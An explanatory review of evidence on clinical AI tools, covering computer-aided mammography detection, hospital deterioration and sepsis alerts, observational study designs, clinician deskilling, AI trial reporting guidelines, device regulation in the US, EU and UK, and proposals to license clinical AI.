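In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) class Gromet's study as one that uses historical controls, with earlier patients as the comparison group. Their own study was larger and more recent than either earlier study. It covers 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. The researchers used tumour registries to identify women diagnosed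 with breast cancer within a year, or before their next screening if that came sooner.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference for in situ cancers was statistically significant. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 16% lower with CAD to 15% higher, which excludes the gain of about 20% that its supporters had hoped for. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

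The two groups of women differed. For example, 83% of the mammograms read with CAD came from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, age and the time since the last mammogram, but radiologists may also have used CAD more often on difficult images. Lehman and colleagues therefore compared the readings that 107 radiologists made with CAD to the same radiologists' readings without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists, but the same radiologist may see different patients at a clinic that has CAD and one that doesn't. The 107 radiologists also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, and the evidence that CAD did harm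 is much weaker than the evidence that it didn't help.

### Why the reader studies misled

Cancer was far more common in the test sets than in screening, which made the false alarms look few relative to the extra cancers found. In the 2003 reader study, CAD led to 58 more correct callbacks and 118 more false ones, or about two false callbacks for each extra cancer. Among 1,000 women of whom five have cancer, the same changes in accuracy would find an average of half a cancer more and call back about 70 more healthy women, or about 140 false callbacks for each extra cancer. Fenton's team estimated from real practice that radiologists using CAD would call back 157 women to find one more cancer, so the reader study had measured the increase in false callbacks quite accurately.

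Radiologists also have more reason to trust CAD's marks in a test set where a quarter of the women have cancer than in routine screening. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, it would find only one more cancer per 1,000 women screened and would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of these marks, and the one correct mark looks like the others.

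CAD may also have changed how radiologists read the unmarked parts of the image. The software in the 2003 study marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on some visible lesions if the software had not marked them. In an invented example, a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, including 56 of the 70 that the software would mark and 24 of the 30 that it wouldn't. With CAD, the radiologist finds 60 of the marked cancers but only 18 of the unmarked ones. The total falls to 78, even though the software marked every additional cancer found.

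In the 2003 study, the software marked both clusters of calcium deposits but only 16 of the 41 other abnormalities. Calcium deposits are a common sign of in situ cancer, which may explain why Lehman and colleagues found more in situ cancers with CAD but no increase in invasive ones. Some of the extra in situ cancers may have been overdiagnosed, so finding them is a weak gain.

*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of the same kind on newer software, a deep-learning program called cmAssist. The program's maker funded the study. Seven radiologists read 122 mammograms, including 90 on which other radiologists had missed a cancer while using the older kind of CAD. When the seven saw the program's marks, their average sensitivity rose from 51% to 62%, and false callbacks rose by less than one percentage point.

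The study had only 32 normal mammograms, so one extra false callback changed a radiologist's rate by three percentage points. The radiologists called back 22% of the normal cases before they saw the program's marks, far more than in ordinary screening. Although three-quarters of the mammograms showed cancer, each radiologist ignored the marks on an average of 17 cancers. Newer software may well be much better than its predecessor, as MASAI suggests, but a test set like this cannot establish how radiologists will respond to it in screening.

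CAD was already part of American screening by the time the evidence was clear. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, radiologists read 83% of screening mammograms digitally with CAD by 2012. Medicare paid roughly $7 per use and many private insurers paid more than $20, which came to over $400 million a year. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, in The Hospitalist, is adapted from Fenton's commentary accompanying the 2015 study.

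### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert

The evidence that hospital AI saves lives also comes largely from observational studies. The largest is of the Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, uses in its hospitals in northern California. Every hour, the program estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on data such as vital signs, blood tests and other illnesses. It sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%, a threshold that produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches about half of the deteriorations.

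Ward staff don't see the scores. Nurses at a remote centre check the patient's record and contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The hospitals had rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock who had no regular patients, so the program gave patients extra attention as well as predictions.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluates the system that Kaiser introduced in stages at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers recalculated every patient's score from stored records so that they could compare patients who set off an alert at a hospital with the system and patients who would have set one off at a hospital that did not yet have it. Within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died.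 After adjustment for illness, hospital and time, the relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78–0.90), and the estimated difference in mortality was 3.8 percentage points. About 8% of ward patients reached the threshold, so this difference corresponds to three deaths averted per 1,000 ward patients.

Most of the comparison patients came from earlier dates, because the group included everyone who would have triggered an alert in the year before the first hospital started using the system. If deaths were falling anyway, the raw comparison makes the alert look more effective than it was. The figures for individual hospitals suggest that this happened. At the six that started last, between November 2018 and January 2019, the death rate was 15–23% before the system and 6–13% after it. Few treatments cut deaths by so much in a few weeks. Chance probably contributed, because these six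 hospitals had only 1,063 stays with alerts, but each "before" figure is also an average over more than three years, so it would include any higher death rates from earlier in that period. The analysis adjusted for changes over time, which may be one reason the 23% raw reduction shrank to 16%.

The researchers also checked patients who never reached the alert threshold. Their risk of death hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93–1.02). If care at these hospitals had improved for everyone, these patients should have benefited too. The result is reassuring, but an improvement limited to the care of very ill patients would not show up in this group.

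However, the researchers looked for changes in treatment, vital-sign measurements and patients' instructions about resuscitation, and found none large enough to explain the fall in deaths. They accept that a broad change in hospital culture might account for the result. They had planned to measure deaths within 90 days but switched to 30 days because Kaiser wanted an early evaluation. Escobar also cites a much smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which alerts to a rapid-response team shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

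Kaiser randomized the rollout order only for the three hospitals where it expected the most deaths and other events. It ordered the other 16 by geography and by when its installation teams were available. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that the early hospitals may have had better computer systems or rapid-response staffing, and rates the study at moderate risk of bias. The analysis adjusts for permanent differences between hospitals but not for the possibility that some were improving faster than others.

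The programme probably saved some lives, since the randomised SCREEN trial found a reduction of similar size. But the Kaiser estimate covers the whole programme, including remote nurses and rapid-response staff, so a hospital that bought only the software should not expect the same result.

### Two sepsis systems

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert that prompts a clinician to confirm each warning in the patient's record. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five American hospitals, where it had monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which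 implies a risk of about 14% instead of about 18%.

All of these patients had the alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones. Patients whose clinicians respond quickly may differ in ways the record doesn't capture. In the invented example below, confirming an alert has no effect, but clinicians on well-staffed shifts confirm more alerts and give better care.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Not confirmed in time | Deaths |
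|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Short-staffed shifts | 100 | 16 (16%) | 400 | 64 (16%) |
| All | 500 | 56 (11.2%) | 500 | 74 (14.8%) |

Quick confirmation appears to reduce mortality by 3.6 percentage points, and adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove the difference. The bias could also understate any benefit, if clinicians responded fastest to the most obviously ill patients. The internal medicine review rates this study at serious risk of bias.

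A hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS needs a comparison between patients treated with the system and patients treated without it, which even an unbiased estimate would not provide.

Boussina and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2024 for COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses when an emergency patient may have sepsis. As mentioned earlier, it sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, before and after the alert began. The researchers used the earlier data to forecast what the death rate would have been without the alert, allowing for the season, the trend, how busy the departments were and how ill the patients were. The actual rate was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%.

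A fall of 1.9 deaths per 100 patients is large for the change in care that the researchers measured. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments, known as the sepsis bundle, rose by 5.0 percentage points. If the bundle were the only cause of the fall, it would have saved 38% of the additional patients who received it, although only about 11% of all patients would have been expected to die. Part of the benefit may have come from care that the bundle doesn't record, such as a doctor arriving sooner. Antibiotics came earlier only when the nurse responded to the alert by saying that they would notify a doctor immediately. The true effect may also be close to the bottom of the interval, or something else may have lowered the death rate.

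The study had no comparison hospital, so the forecast cannot account for unrelated changes at the same time, such as new staff or a new antibiotic policy. Extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could also have lowered the death rate, the same problem as in the smaller sepsis trials.

### Better comparisons without randomising patients

The choice of comparison can greatly change an observational study's result. In this invented example, Hospital A turns on a sepsis alert at the start of year 4, and Hospital B never has one. The figures are death rates among patients with sepsis.

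| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12.0% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Hospital B | 13.0% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 10.9% |

Hospital A's death rate averaged 11.5% over the first three years, falling by half a percentage point a year, and was 9.5% in year 4. A simple before-and-after study compares the three-year average with the year 4 rate and attributes the whole fall of 2.0 percentage points to the alert. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend to year 4, which gives 10.5%, and attributes only 1.0 point to the alert. The COMPOSER analysis is based on this principle.

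In year 4, Hospital A's rate fell by 1.5 points. Hospital B's rate also fell faster than usual, by 1.1 points, perhaps because both hospitals adopted a new treatment guideline. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts Hospital B's change from Hospital A's and attributes the remaining 0.4 points, a fifth of the simple estimate, to the alert. It assumes that without the alert the two hospitals' rates would have changed by the same amount. Their matching trends in years 1 to 3 make this plausible but cannot prove it.

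A staggered rollout like Kaiser's provides several comparison hospitals and becomes a stepped-wedge trial if the order is random. Health systems that introduce a tool in stages could often draw lots for the order with little extra effort, although Kaiser's installation teams could not work at every hospital at once.

Researchers can also compare patients whose scores fall just above and just below an alert's threshold. These patients are nearly the same, but only those above the threshold set off an alert. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applies it to the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that warns staff when a patient may be getting worse, on four general medicine wards at an academic hospital. At the threshold, the alert lowered the risk of needing urgent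 escalation of care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The interval is wide because only 963 of the 9,938 patients had scores close enough to the threshold to be included. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold, and those with much higher scores may benefit more or less.

When researchers have only records, they can emulate a trial. They write down the trial they would have liked to run: who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and what they would measure. They then apply those rules to the records. This prevents some mistakes easy to make with data like those from TREWS. Suppose 1,000 patients set off an alert, and 20 die within three hours, before anyone has confirmed it. Clinicians confirm the alert within those three hours for half of the other 980, and 10% of each half die. If the researchers put the 20 early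 deaths in the unconfirmed group, 13.5% of that group die, compared with 10.0% of the confirmed group, although confirmation made no difference.

In an emulated trial, follow-up starts when the alert goes off. A patient who dies in the first hour could still have belonged to either group, so the analysis counts the death in both, and the apparent benefit disappears. Emulation cannot correct for short-staffed shifts if the records omit staffing levels, so it works best when they include the main reasons for clinicians' decisions.

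### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

Trial protocols often specify when clinicians use AI, but doctors in ordinary practice may use it for only some patients. Germany's PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 breast-screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, and each could choose a viewer with or without AI. The AI viewer labelled mammograms that the software classified as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, the viewer marked the suspicious spot and prompted the radiologist to look again.

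At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the other. After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 per 1,000 in the other.

Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, which makes the study realistic but weakens the comparison. Some may have used it for difficult mammograms, and others to get through easy ones. The most skilled radiologists may also have used it more or less often than their colleagues. The researchers adjusted for the software's rating of each mammogram and for which radiologists had read it. This accounts for the most obvious differences, but not for anything a radiologist noticed that the software's rating did not reflect.

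MASAI, a randomised trial, found a 29% increase in cancer detection, and its confidence interval overlaps PRAIM's. PRAIM, in which 119 radiologists used the software as they liked, adds evidence that detection also rises in ordinary clinics. PRAIM's published results do not include interval cancers, so they do not show how many of the extra cancers would have become dangerous.

### Loss of skill

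Using software may also change how well clinicians work without it, and a trial that measures them only while they use it cannot detect this. Researchers looked for this effect at four colonoscopy centres in Poland, in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The centres had introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software, so the researchers could measure how well the same doctors performed without it.

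In the three months before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about three-quarters of the average gain of 8 points in the trials of the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have grown used to waiting for the software to point out polyps, much as radiologists may have paid less attention to areas that CAD left unmarked.

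The study is a before-and-after comparison, with the weaknesses already described, and one of its results is a reason for caution. On days when the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation would also account for some of the drop on days without the software.

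A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then having both groups examine patients unaided. Until someone runs one, a colonoscopy centre can schedule regular days without the software and track each doctor's detection rate on them. It would need to compare those rates with rates at centres that have never used the software, because a fall at both kinds of centre would suggest that the patients had changed.

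## Reporting guidelines and what regulators require

Ong and colleagues found that reports of heart-care trials often omitted the software version. Without it, readers can't tell whether a trial's result applies to the product now on sale. To prevent gaps like this, groups of researchers, clinicians and journal editors have written reporting guidelines, each a checklist of what authors should state about one kind of study. Regulators separately decide how much evidence a company needs before it can sell a tool.

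### A checklist for each kind of study

| Guideline | What it is for | A study of this kind described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or validating a prediction model | Michigan's 2021 validation of the Epic Sepsis Model |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Measuring diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard | The imaging studies that Liu, Faes and colleagues reviewed |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use with real patients | Google's trial run of AMIE before urgent appointments |
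| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | The protocol of a randomised trial, written in advance | The plan for a trial like MASAI |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | The report of a randomised trial | The Kenyan trial of AI Consult |
| CHART (2025) | Testing a chatbot's health advice | Bean and colleagues' tests of chatbots without users |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the risk of bias in prediction-model studies | Any of the sepsis validations |

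The last column shows the guideline that fits each study, which may differ from the one the study used. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) arranges most of these guidelines by stage of evaluation, from tests on stored data, through silent running and early live use, to randomised trials.

Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study's methods could have distorted its result. Its questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer answering the questions about data would have reason to mark down the Hypotension Prediction Index's validation, which left out moments when blood pressure was between 65 and 75 mmHg.

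### What CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI add

CONSORT is the general checklist for reports of randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for trials of AI, chosen after a survey of 103 experts and a vote at a two-day meeting.

Under these items, authors state which version of the software they tested, whether earlier studies used the same one, and what changed if the developer updated it during the trial. This matters because versions can differ considerably in accuracy, as the old and new Epic sepsis models did on the same patients.

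Several items concern the software's input data. Authors should say what made an input acceptable, how staff obtained it, and what happened to patients whose data were missing or too poor to use. If a trial drops everyone with a blurry scan, its result doesn't apply to patients who can't lie still. Even the file format can matter. The Toronto kidney model failed because the hospital's new images were PNG files and the old ones were JPEGs.

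Liu and colleagues also ask authors to report who used the software, what training users needed, what the output looked like and how it affected decisions. In their example, a program estimates the probability of skin cancer. Authors should say how staff were meant to act on the estimate, such as by removing any growth with a probability above 80%, and whether staff did so.

Authors should also describe any analysis of the software's errors, or explain why they did none. Software can make unexpected mistakes and repeat them at every hospital that installs it. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the panel judged the advice in some red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, which readers could not have learned from the rates of treatment failure.

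The experts left out systems that keep learning during use because they knew of no examples in health care in 2020. Liu and colleagues wrote the AI items to fit the 2010 version of CONSORT's general checklist, which was revised in 2025.

DECIDE-AI covers the stage between a silent trial and a large randomised one, when clinicians first use a tool on real patients. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Its main addition is treating the clinicians as study participants. Authors report how they recruited and trained the clinicians, how often the clinicians used the tool, how often they disagreed with it and why, and whether their performance changed with practice. In Google's study of AMIE, for example, doctors could not read AMIE's summary before some visits, so any effect on those visits could not have come from its advice to the doctors.

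Developers may change a tool during such a study if the report gives the date of each change, the reason for it and any difference in results afterwards. These details can be useful. Readers of Korom and colleagues' account of AI Consult, for example, can see that the benefit appeared only after Penda changed the software and appointed coaches.

Vasey and colleagues made a comparison group optional because these studies are usually too small to show that a tool works. They also left out clinicians' trust in the tool and how well clinicians can understand its reasoning, because researchers have no accepted way to measure either. They dropped two proposed items on costs, which many of the experts regarded as a separate subject.

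### How well authors comply

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI appeared. The median trial complied with 90% of the full checklist. But most items on that checklist are general, such as describing the trial design, and the reviewers counted inapplicable items as met.

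*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of trials published up to April 2026, nearly all of which tested language models. The table compares the two reviews on items specific to AI.

| What authors should report | Martindale and colleagues, 65 AI trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
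| Software version | 20% | 23% |
| Which inputs were acceptable | 74% | 4% |
| How staff obtained and chose inputs | 97% | 12% |
| What happened to poor or missing inputs | 63% | 0% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Access to the tool or its code | 42% | 42% |

The two columns don't show that reporting got worse. Ko and colleagues counted an item as reported only if a paper covered every part of it, and excluded items that did not apply. When they gave credit for partial answers, the score for obtaining and choosing inputs rose from 12% to 46%, but the score for poor or missing inputs rose only to 5%. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, a review of 35 trials, also found too little information about inputs, errors and access to the tool.

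In Ko and colleagues' review, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the others. Some of the difference may exist because careful researchers are more likely to look for a checklist. If journals required CONSORT-AI, they could find out how much the checklist itself helps, but Martindale and colleagues found that only two of the 52 journals in their review required it and one more recommended it.

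Reports were least complete for tools that the public uses. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of 38 on tools for patients or other laypeople did. Laypeople need the explanation more, since participants in Bean and colleagues' study struggled to pick out the correct suggestions.

### Language models and the gaps in the checklists

Some items are hard to apply to a chatbot. A hospital can reject an image below a certain resolution before it reaches the software, but patients write their messages to a chatbot during the trial and may leave out an important symptom. Ko and colleagues suggest that authors instead describe any templates or instructions the users had, and say what users were not supposed to enter, such as identifying details.

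The version item is also too narrow, because two trials of the same model could be testing quite different tools. "GPT-4" was the name of several models with different abilities, and a model may behave differently on a public website than when researchers connect to it directly. Developers can also change the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation, but only 27% of the reports gave it. The temperature setting controls how much a model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. Its leading diagnosis was correct 100% of the time at the lowest temperature and 89.4% at the highest, and the average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to about 26.

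Two guidelines from 2025 cover much of this reporting. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or evaluate language models, and MI-CLAIM-GEN is for research on generative AI in health. Neither is designed for randomised trials, so Ko and colleagues propose extending CONSORT-AI to include the AI system's full set of components, system prompt, settings, date of use and means of access.

### What a complete report cannot fix

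A guideline improves what authors report, but it can't fix a weak design or a poorly chosen endpoint. Vasey and colleagues warn readers not to treat compliance as a sign of good methods. A trial that measures only how many polyps doctors find could meet every item of CONSORT-AI and still not show whether the software prevents cancer.

Following a checklist also doesn't make a trial large enough. The median trial in Ko and colleagues' review had 100 participants. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial with 50 participants in each arm, and an outcome that about half of them have, can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more.

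Guidelines can help indirectly if researchers read them early. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the SPIRIT-AI paper, covers the plan that researchers write before enrolling anyone. Readers can compare a published plan with the final report and spot a changed endpoint, as in Tsai and colleagues' trial of electrocardiogram alerts. But researchers reported where to find the full protocol for only 31% of the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review.

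### How devices reach the market in the United States

The FDA has three main routes for authorizing medical devices. Most AI tools take the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, and the company can often show this with tests on stored images. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

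When each new product is compared only with its predicate, small losses in performance can add up. In an invented example, the first product detects 90% of cancers, and each later one detects 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate, a difference too small for its study to pick up. The fifth successor detects only 80%, although each product seemed equivalent to its predicate. The comparisons also provide no evidence about patient outcomes if nobody measured them for the first product.

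In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence behind every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
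| Patient outcome as the primary endpoint | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the 34 trials. The primary endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate in 28 trials and a process measure in 3. Industry sponsored 32 trials, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

These figures are probably too low. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summaries of its 510(k) decisions, which can't list a trial that began after the decision. They also searched publications by product name, but a paper may not give the name in its abstract. Han and colleagues found 86 published randomised trials of AI by late 2023, although many of the tools tested may never have had FDA authorisation. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that they may have missed companies' private studies, and that they didn't compare these devices with devices without AI, which may have equally little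 evidence. Even if the true number of devices tested on patient outcomes were ten times higher, it would be about 2% of the total.

Many cleared devices do have evidence of accuracy. George Siontis of the University of Bern and colleagues found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 AI devices at the time of clearance, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for people who work in regulation. Such studies often make a device look more useful than it will be in practice. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) say in *ESR Essentials* that in studies companies submit to regulators, the disease is commonly present in about half the cases, because a more realistic mix would require far more cases. As shown earlier, the same test's positive results are right far less often in a screening programme, where the disease is rarer.

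These counts leave out some software. US law exempts certain programs that advise clinicians, if the clinicians can check the basis of the advice. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance, so stricter clearance rules alone would not have prevented its adoption.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell its product. The Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that a private company, called a notified body, must check. The manufacturer must write a clinical evaluation and keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. It may rely on evidence from a similar product if it has enough access to that product's data to justify the comparison. This is generally harder than naming a predicate in the US.

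The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires evidence of clinical benefit, but its definition of benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a company can often meet the requirement with a study of accuracy. Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed papers for a third of the radiology AI products on sale in the EU. Prof. Valmed had held its CE mark for 17 months when its randomised trial was published. In that trial, doctors using it were no more accurate than doctors using their ordinary resources. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality and human oversight, among other things, but it does not require a trial of patient outcomes.

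Great Britain's rules still derive from older EU directives, and its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, also accepts CE-marked devices. Under these rules, much decision-support software falls into the lowest risk class, so its makers certify it themselves. In the agency's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators work out what evidence new kinds of tool need. NICE advises the health service on what to buy and accepts arguments that link accuracy to the known effect of treatment.

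*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of software for heart scans, concludes that regulatory frameworks share principles but have no common standard for how much evidence is enough. Klontzas and colleagues therefore advise radiologists to test a CE-marked product on their own hospital's scans before relying on it.

### The dispute over requiring outcome trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require evidence in stages. Before clearance, a company would test its tool on varied past data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a study of at least 500 patients in real clinics. Afterwards, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and a patient outcome as the endpoint.

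Trials with 1,000 patients in each arm would often be too small. They could reliably detect a fall in deaths from 6.4% to 3.6%, but very few tools could achieve that. Detecting a fall of half a percentage point takes tens of thousands of patients per arm, as shown earlier. A fixed minimum of this size could therefore produce many inconclusive trials at great expense. Applying it to the 1,357 devices already authorised would require more than 2.7 million participants.

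The most practical objection to a general requirement for outcome trials is cost. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups depend on investors who value FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of outcomes. A company that runs a large trial therefore takes on an expense that its competitors avoid. This is a reason to change who pays for trials. Medicare, for instance, can agree to cover a new treatment only for patients who take part in a study, and it could do the same for AI tools. Trials also cost much less when they use a hospital's own records to assign patients and collect outcomes.

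Opponents also point out that developers replace models faster than researchers can finish trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues agree that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the end. But a trial also shows whether staff respond to the tool's output and whether patients benefit from what the staff then do. These findings remain useful when a new version gives the same kind of output to the same staff, and the developer can check its accuracy on stored cases in days. They are less useful when an update changes what the tool does, such as when a chatbot that answered questions starts ordering tests.

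The FDA already lets a company make future changes to a device without a new application if it has described them, and how it will test them, in a predetermined change control plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues, which found that most makers of AI devices don't use these plans. This suggests that constant updating is less typical of cleared devices than of chatbots, though it doesn't prove that the devices rarely change, because many of them predate the plans.

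The third objection is that delay harms patients. If a tool would avert 0.9 deaths per 1,000 patients, as at the invented hospital, a two-year wait at a hospital with 20,000 patients a year would result in 36 avoidable deaths. But if the tool instead raised deaths by the same amount, the wait would prevent 36 deaths, and nobody knows before a trial which case applies. The kidney alert that Wilson and colleagues tested seemed harmless, yet deaths were higher with it at two of the six hospitals.

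Supporters of early trials reply that a tool becomes hard to test once a hospital depends on it. Developments Today, a news site summarising an MIT Technology Review article about Wiens and Goldenberg's argument, reports that a tool is harder to evaluate or remove once a hospital has bought it, trained staff to use it and built it into routines. Its main example is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Doctors like these programs, which may reduce burnout, but a change in what the notes include could affect later treatment, and few hospitals would now withdraw the software from half their doctors to test this.

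Computer-aided detection in mammography and Epic's first sepsis model support this argument, since both stayed in wide use after disappointing results in studies.

Basing the requirement on how a tool is used would address many of the objections. Software that takes over a reading task without changing treatment could go on sale after a good accuracy study. An alert that changes who gets treatment is a better candidate for a required trial, ideally run while the alert is first being installed, when some wards have to wait for it anyway.

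### Licensing AI like a clinician

None of these rules was designed for software that sees patients by itself. In 2025, a bill before the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, proposed letting AI prescribe medicines without human sign-off. In response, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* whether the US should license AI. They argued that the FDA's approach had mostly dealt with narrow, well-defined tasks, whereas language models can do many different tasks.

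Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a detailed licensing scheme for clinical AI in JAMA on April 29, 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, with the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, much as newly qualified doctors do, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed well enough, it would get a licence for certain tasks, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would last a year or two, and the AI would hand over any case outside its scope.

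Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the system. Bergman's main argument is the shortage of doctors. He thinks only AI that works alone can close a gap of tens of thousands of doctors, because helping existing doctors work faster adds limited capacity and may exhaust them.

Exams are a weak first test for AI. Leading language models already score well above the median, so requiring an exam pass would exclude few of them. An employer can also infer less from a model's exam score than from a person's. A person who passes has usually spent years learning to talk to patients as well, but a model can answer exam questions correctly and still fail to get the facts it needs from a patient. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study did far better when given full written scenarios than when members of the public had to describe the problem to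 them.

The supervised stage would be more informative, though its value depends on how many visits it covers. If an AI caused serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 visits, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case in 500 supervised visits. Supervisors would need to review about 3,000 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would also need to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, or they might just agree with it. A licensed model's mistake could also affect more patients than a licensed doctor's, because the model could repeat it at every clinic that uses it.

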